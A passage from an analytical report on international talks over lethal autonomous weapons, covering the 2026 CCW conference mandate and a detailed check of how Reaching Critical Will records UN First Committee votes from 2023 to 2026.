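In August 2026, a week before the expert group's final session, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 joint appeal. This time they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The session ended on 5 September with an agreed text. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had accepted it. That is the CCW's entire membership, so the figure shows that no party blocked the text but is little guide to how many liked it. The news agency AFP said the text defined lethal autonomous weapons systems and was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

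An agreed definition matters because India and China had both asked for one in 2023, but reaching one did not end resistance to negotiations. Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, still counted India among the main opponents, with the United States, Russia and Israel. It named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leaders of the effort to start negotiating in November.

The First Committee approved its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons that autumn, with support from 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The decision on negotiations remained with the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. He had originally wanted states to conclude one by the end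 of that year.

Procedure took up much of the week. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave a bleaker account when Deen interviewed him for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). He said that Russia had blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, the conference never formally adopted an agenda, and delegates had worked informally throughout.

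By the middle of the week, 98 states had backed a legally binding instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Acheson had counted 100 supporters of new law in October 2023. The two counts may use different criteria, but they give no sign that support had grown much in three years. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block a mandate to negotiate such rules.

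The parties reached a deal after four in the morning on the last day. By Rauf's account, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate", and the parties dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The new mandate goes beyond the 2023 one in one respect, because the experts will now work on an instrument and not only on its elements. But like the earlier mandate, it leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

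The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. He said the next task was to determine which weapons humanitarian law might ban and which ones states should regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). His description retains the two-tier idea, although the mandate omits the matching words. Stop Killer Robots said the mandate did not genuinely prepare the way for a binding instrument. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

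Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW. The Oslo Process, the Norwegian-led talks that produced the treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008 after efforts in the CCW stalled, is a precedent. Rauf told Deen that supporters of a treaty were increasingly prepared to take this route, but that it would depend on whether the next two years of work in Geneva produced meaningful results.

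## How does Reaching Critical Will track votes and statements, and how reliable is the record?

Reaching Critical Will publishes the General Assembly's vote totals on a separate web page for each session, along with the names of the delegations that explained their votes. The totals are very accurate, but they do not show how each state voted. The votes are an obvious source for any group of states that negotiated outside the CCW and needed to know who might join it, though a vote in favour is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty.

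### What the pages contain

Each page lists the First Committee's drafts in order of their L. numbers. Under each title, Reaching Critical Will names the states that made general statements (comments on a draft that do not explain a vote) and those that gave explanations of vote. It then gives the committee's results, followed by the plenary's, as three figures for yes, no and abstain. "PP" stands for a preambular paragraph and "OP" for an operative one. The 2024 and 2025 pages often name the states that asked for a vote, but the 2023 entry on autonomous weapons does not.

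Keeping these pages takes a lot of work. In 2025, the committee's rapporteur counted 160 requests for votes on drafts or parts of drafts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

Reaching Critical Will also archives statements, including some made outside the First Committee. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, links to the archive's copy of the joint statement that Brazil delivered for 42 countries in Geneva in September 2025.

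The resolutions pages sort explanations of vote by draft, so readers can miss relevant remarks. On 6 November 2025, while explaining its vote on L.46, the draft on military AI, Russia dismissed that year's New York consultations on autonomous weapons as a repetition of well-known positions by "a limited number of participating States", according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). A reader who checked only the entry for autonomous weapons would not find the speech.

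### Checking the 2025 entry

The entry for L.41 names the United States, Iran and Russia as the states that requested votes. It lists eleven explanations of vote: two from Russia, one from the United Kingdom for a group of states, and one each from Iran, the United States, Austria, Liberia, Indonesia, China, Israel and India. It then gives the committee and plenary results for votes on eleven paragraphs and on the whole text.

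The best check on the committee figures is the UN secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), issued after the session. All twelve results match, as do the committee results for three other 2025 drafts (L.4 and L.43 on nuclear weapons and L.46 on military AI), making 56 results without a discrepancy. The plenary totals for L.41 and nine other drafts match the UN's press release.

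The UN list also includes details that Reaching Critical Will leaves out. It names 31 sponsors of L.41, led by Austria, and records that the committee approved the draft at its 26th meeting with an oral correction. Most importantly, it shows how each state voted on the whole text and on every disputed paragraph. But it does not cover the plenary votes or record who requested or explained votes, so a researcher needs both sources.

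The entry lists Austria's 2025 speech under explanations of vote, but it probably belongs under general statements. The chair said in 2023 that a main sponsor should not explain its position on its own text, and Reaching Critical Will listed Austria under general statements that year.

The numbers also contain occasional errors. Reaching Critical Will's 2024 page lists the plenary result for the first operative paragraph of the military AI draft as 141-0-2. That totals 143 votes, compared with 153 on the second operative paragraph, so the result was probably 141-0-12.

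Other sources make mistakes too. Arms Control Today reported 166 votes in favour of L.46 in the 2025 committee, but the UN list and Reaching Critical Will both give 163. The UN General Assembly catalogue record for resolution 80/57, the final version of L.41, lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, though China abstained and Russia voted against. The sponsorship note cites the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the vote took place at the 52nd, so a cataloguer may have attached the note to the wrong resolution.

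### The results from 2023 to 2026

The table gives results as yes-no-abstain. The percentages are yes votes as a share of all votes cast, including abstentions.

| Year | Draft | Committee | Yes share | Plenary | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | L.56 | 164-5-8 | 92.7% | 152-4-11 | 91.0% |
| 2024 | L.77 | 161-3-13 | 91.0% | 166-3-15 | 90.2% |
| 2025 | L.41 | 156-5-8 | 92.3% | 164-6-7 | 92.7% |
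| 2026 | – | 163 in favour | – | – | – |

The figures for 2023 and 2025 come from Reaching Critical Will. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) reproduces a UN press release that gives the same committee total for 2023. For 2024, the committee vote comes from Stop Killer Robots and the plenary vote from the UN General Assembly record. The 2026 figure comes from a Stop Killer Robots headline, which gives only the votes in favour. In 2024 and 2025, the plenary vote took place about a month after the committee vote.

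In the committee, the share of voting states in favour hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Yes votes fell by eight, but so did the number of states voting, from 177 to 169. In the plenary, yes votes rose by twelve over the same period. Anyone who compares one year's committee vote with another year's plenary vote can therefore find a trend that does not exist.

Turnout also explains much of the difference between the two stages. In the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, Podar (2024) attributed the five extra yes votes in the 2024 plenary to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Podar also noted that the total had risen from 152 the year before. The share in favour fell slightly, however, because more states voted and more abstained.

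The 163 votes in favour in 2026 were seven more than in the previous year's committee. Without the numbers of votes against and abstentions, readers cannot tell whether support grew or more delegations were present.

### Who voted against, and who changed sides

In the First Committee's 2023 vote on the draft resolution, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, but abstentions rose to 13 in the committee and 15 in the plenary.

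In the 2025 committee, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. In the plenary, Burundi changed its abstention to a vote against, and the other twelve states voted as before.

The committee votes in 2023 and 2025 both had five votes against and eight abstentions, but only Belarus and Russia opposed both texts. The other three opponents in 2023, India, Mali and Niger, had switched to yes by 2025. Reaching Critical Will's totals don't show these changes, which is their most serious limitation for anyone studying the politics of the issue.

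The United States changed its position the most, from a conditional yes in 2023 to a no in 2025. In 2025 it still voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. It opposed the other four, including the third operative paragraph, which concerns future negotiations.

India, by contrast, changed its vote from no to yes. L.41 leaves more to the CCW, which may have helped, since India had argued in 2023 that the subject belonged there. But India abstained on three paragraphs, again including the one on future negotiations.

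China abstained on the whole text in 2023 and 2025, and in the 2025 committee votes it also abstained on all eleven paragraphs. Russia has been the most consistent major opponent. In 2025 it voted against five paragraphs and abstained on the other six.

Ukraine's position is harder to determine. It neither opposed the 2023 draft nor abstained on it. In 2025 its name is missing from every list of votes on L.41, both on individual paragraphs and on the whole text. Its delegation had voted on L.46 that morning, so it may have chosen not to vote on L.41, but the United Nations list does not include reasons.

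### The paragraph votes of 2023

The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of L.56 in 2023. Reaching Critical Will's entry shows the most opposition, five votes, to the paragraph noting a Human Rights Council resolution (148-5-8). Four states voted against acknowledging conferences held outside the CCW (147-4-11). Three opposed inviting views from organisations, scientists and industry (152-3-9), and three opposed putting the subject on the next year's agenda (154-3-9).

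No state voted against the first operative paragraph, on the urgent need to address the problem (154-0-12), or against the request for governments' views (150-0-16), which drew the most abstentions. The votes on the other preambular paragraphs were 148-1-12 for the first, 151-0-11 for the third, 149-1-13 for the fourth, 152-0-12 for the eighth and 152-0-13 for the ninth. The plenary votes followed a similar pattern.

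Between 161 and 166 states took part in these votes on individual paragraphs, compared with 177 in the vote on the whole text. A paragraph can therefore have fewer yes votes than the resolution without being less popular.

The totals also show one vote against each of the first and fourth preambular paragraphs, neither of which was among the four that Russia had said it would oppose. If Russia kept to its plan, another state cast those votes, and the entry does not identify it.

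### Selection in the Monitor

The resolutions pages list the names of all delegations that explained their votes, whatever their positions. The entry for L.56 lists 17, including Russia, India, China and Israel. If anything, explanations of vote overrepresent doubters, because a government that is satisfied with a draft has less reason to explain its vote.

The Monitor's articles depend far more on their writers' choices. Russia's explanation of its vote on L.56 is a useful test because the United Nations verbatim record contains the full speech and Acheson wrote about the result three days later. Acheson accurately reported Russia's objection to the forum but omitted the legal argument that was Russia's main reason for opposing a treaty in any forum.

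Opponents and sceptics also tend to get less space, as in Connolly's column of October 2023. There are exceptions, such as Acheson's editorial of 1 November 2025, which quoted American and Russian objections to limits on military AI. One speech and a few articles are too small a sample to measure how the Monitor selected material over four years, but they do show that a reader who wants an opponent's reasons should read the explanation of vote.

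### Why a yes vote does not show support for a treaty

The United States had supported the 2023 resolution without wanting treaty negotiations, and the 2025 paragraph votes show that other governments had reservations too. India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea voted for L.41 as a whole but abstained on its paragraph about future negotiations, although the paragraph did not specify a treaty. Poland and Nicaragua voted for the paragraph but abstained on the whole text, so abstaining on the resolution does not prove opposition to negotiations either.

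Counts of treaty supporters are much lower than the number of votes for the resolutions. In the First Committee in 2026, 163 states voted yes, but that November Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument, which leaves at least 65 yes voters uncounted. Reuters and The Brussels Times gave figures close to 98. Some of the uncounted states may not have spoken at the meeting of the CCW's parties in Geneva, so it would be wrong to treat them all as opponents.

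Fewer states have endorsed a specific text. According to Automated Decision Research, more than 70 accepted the Geneva group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations by September 2026, up from 42 a year earlier. This figure measures support for negotiating from that text within the CCW, and some of those states might not join a separate process.
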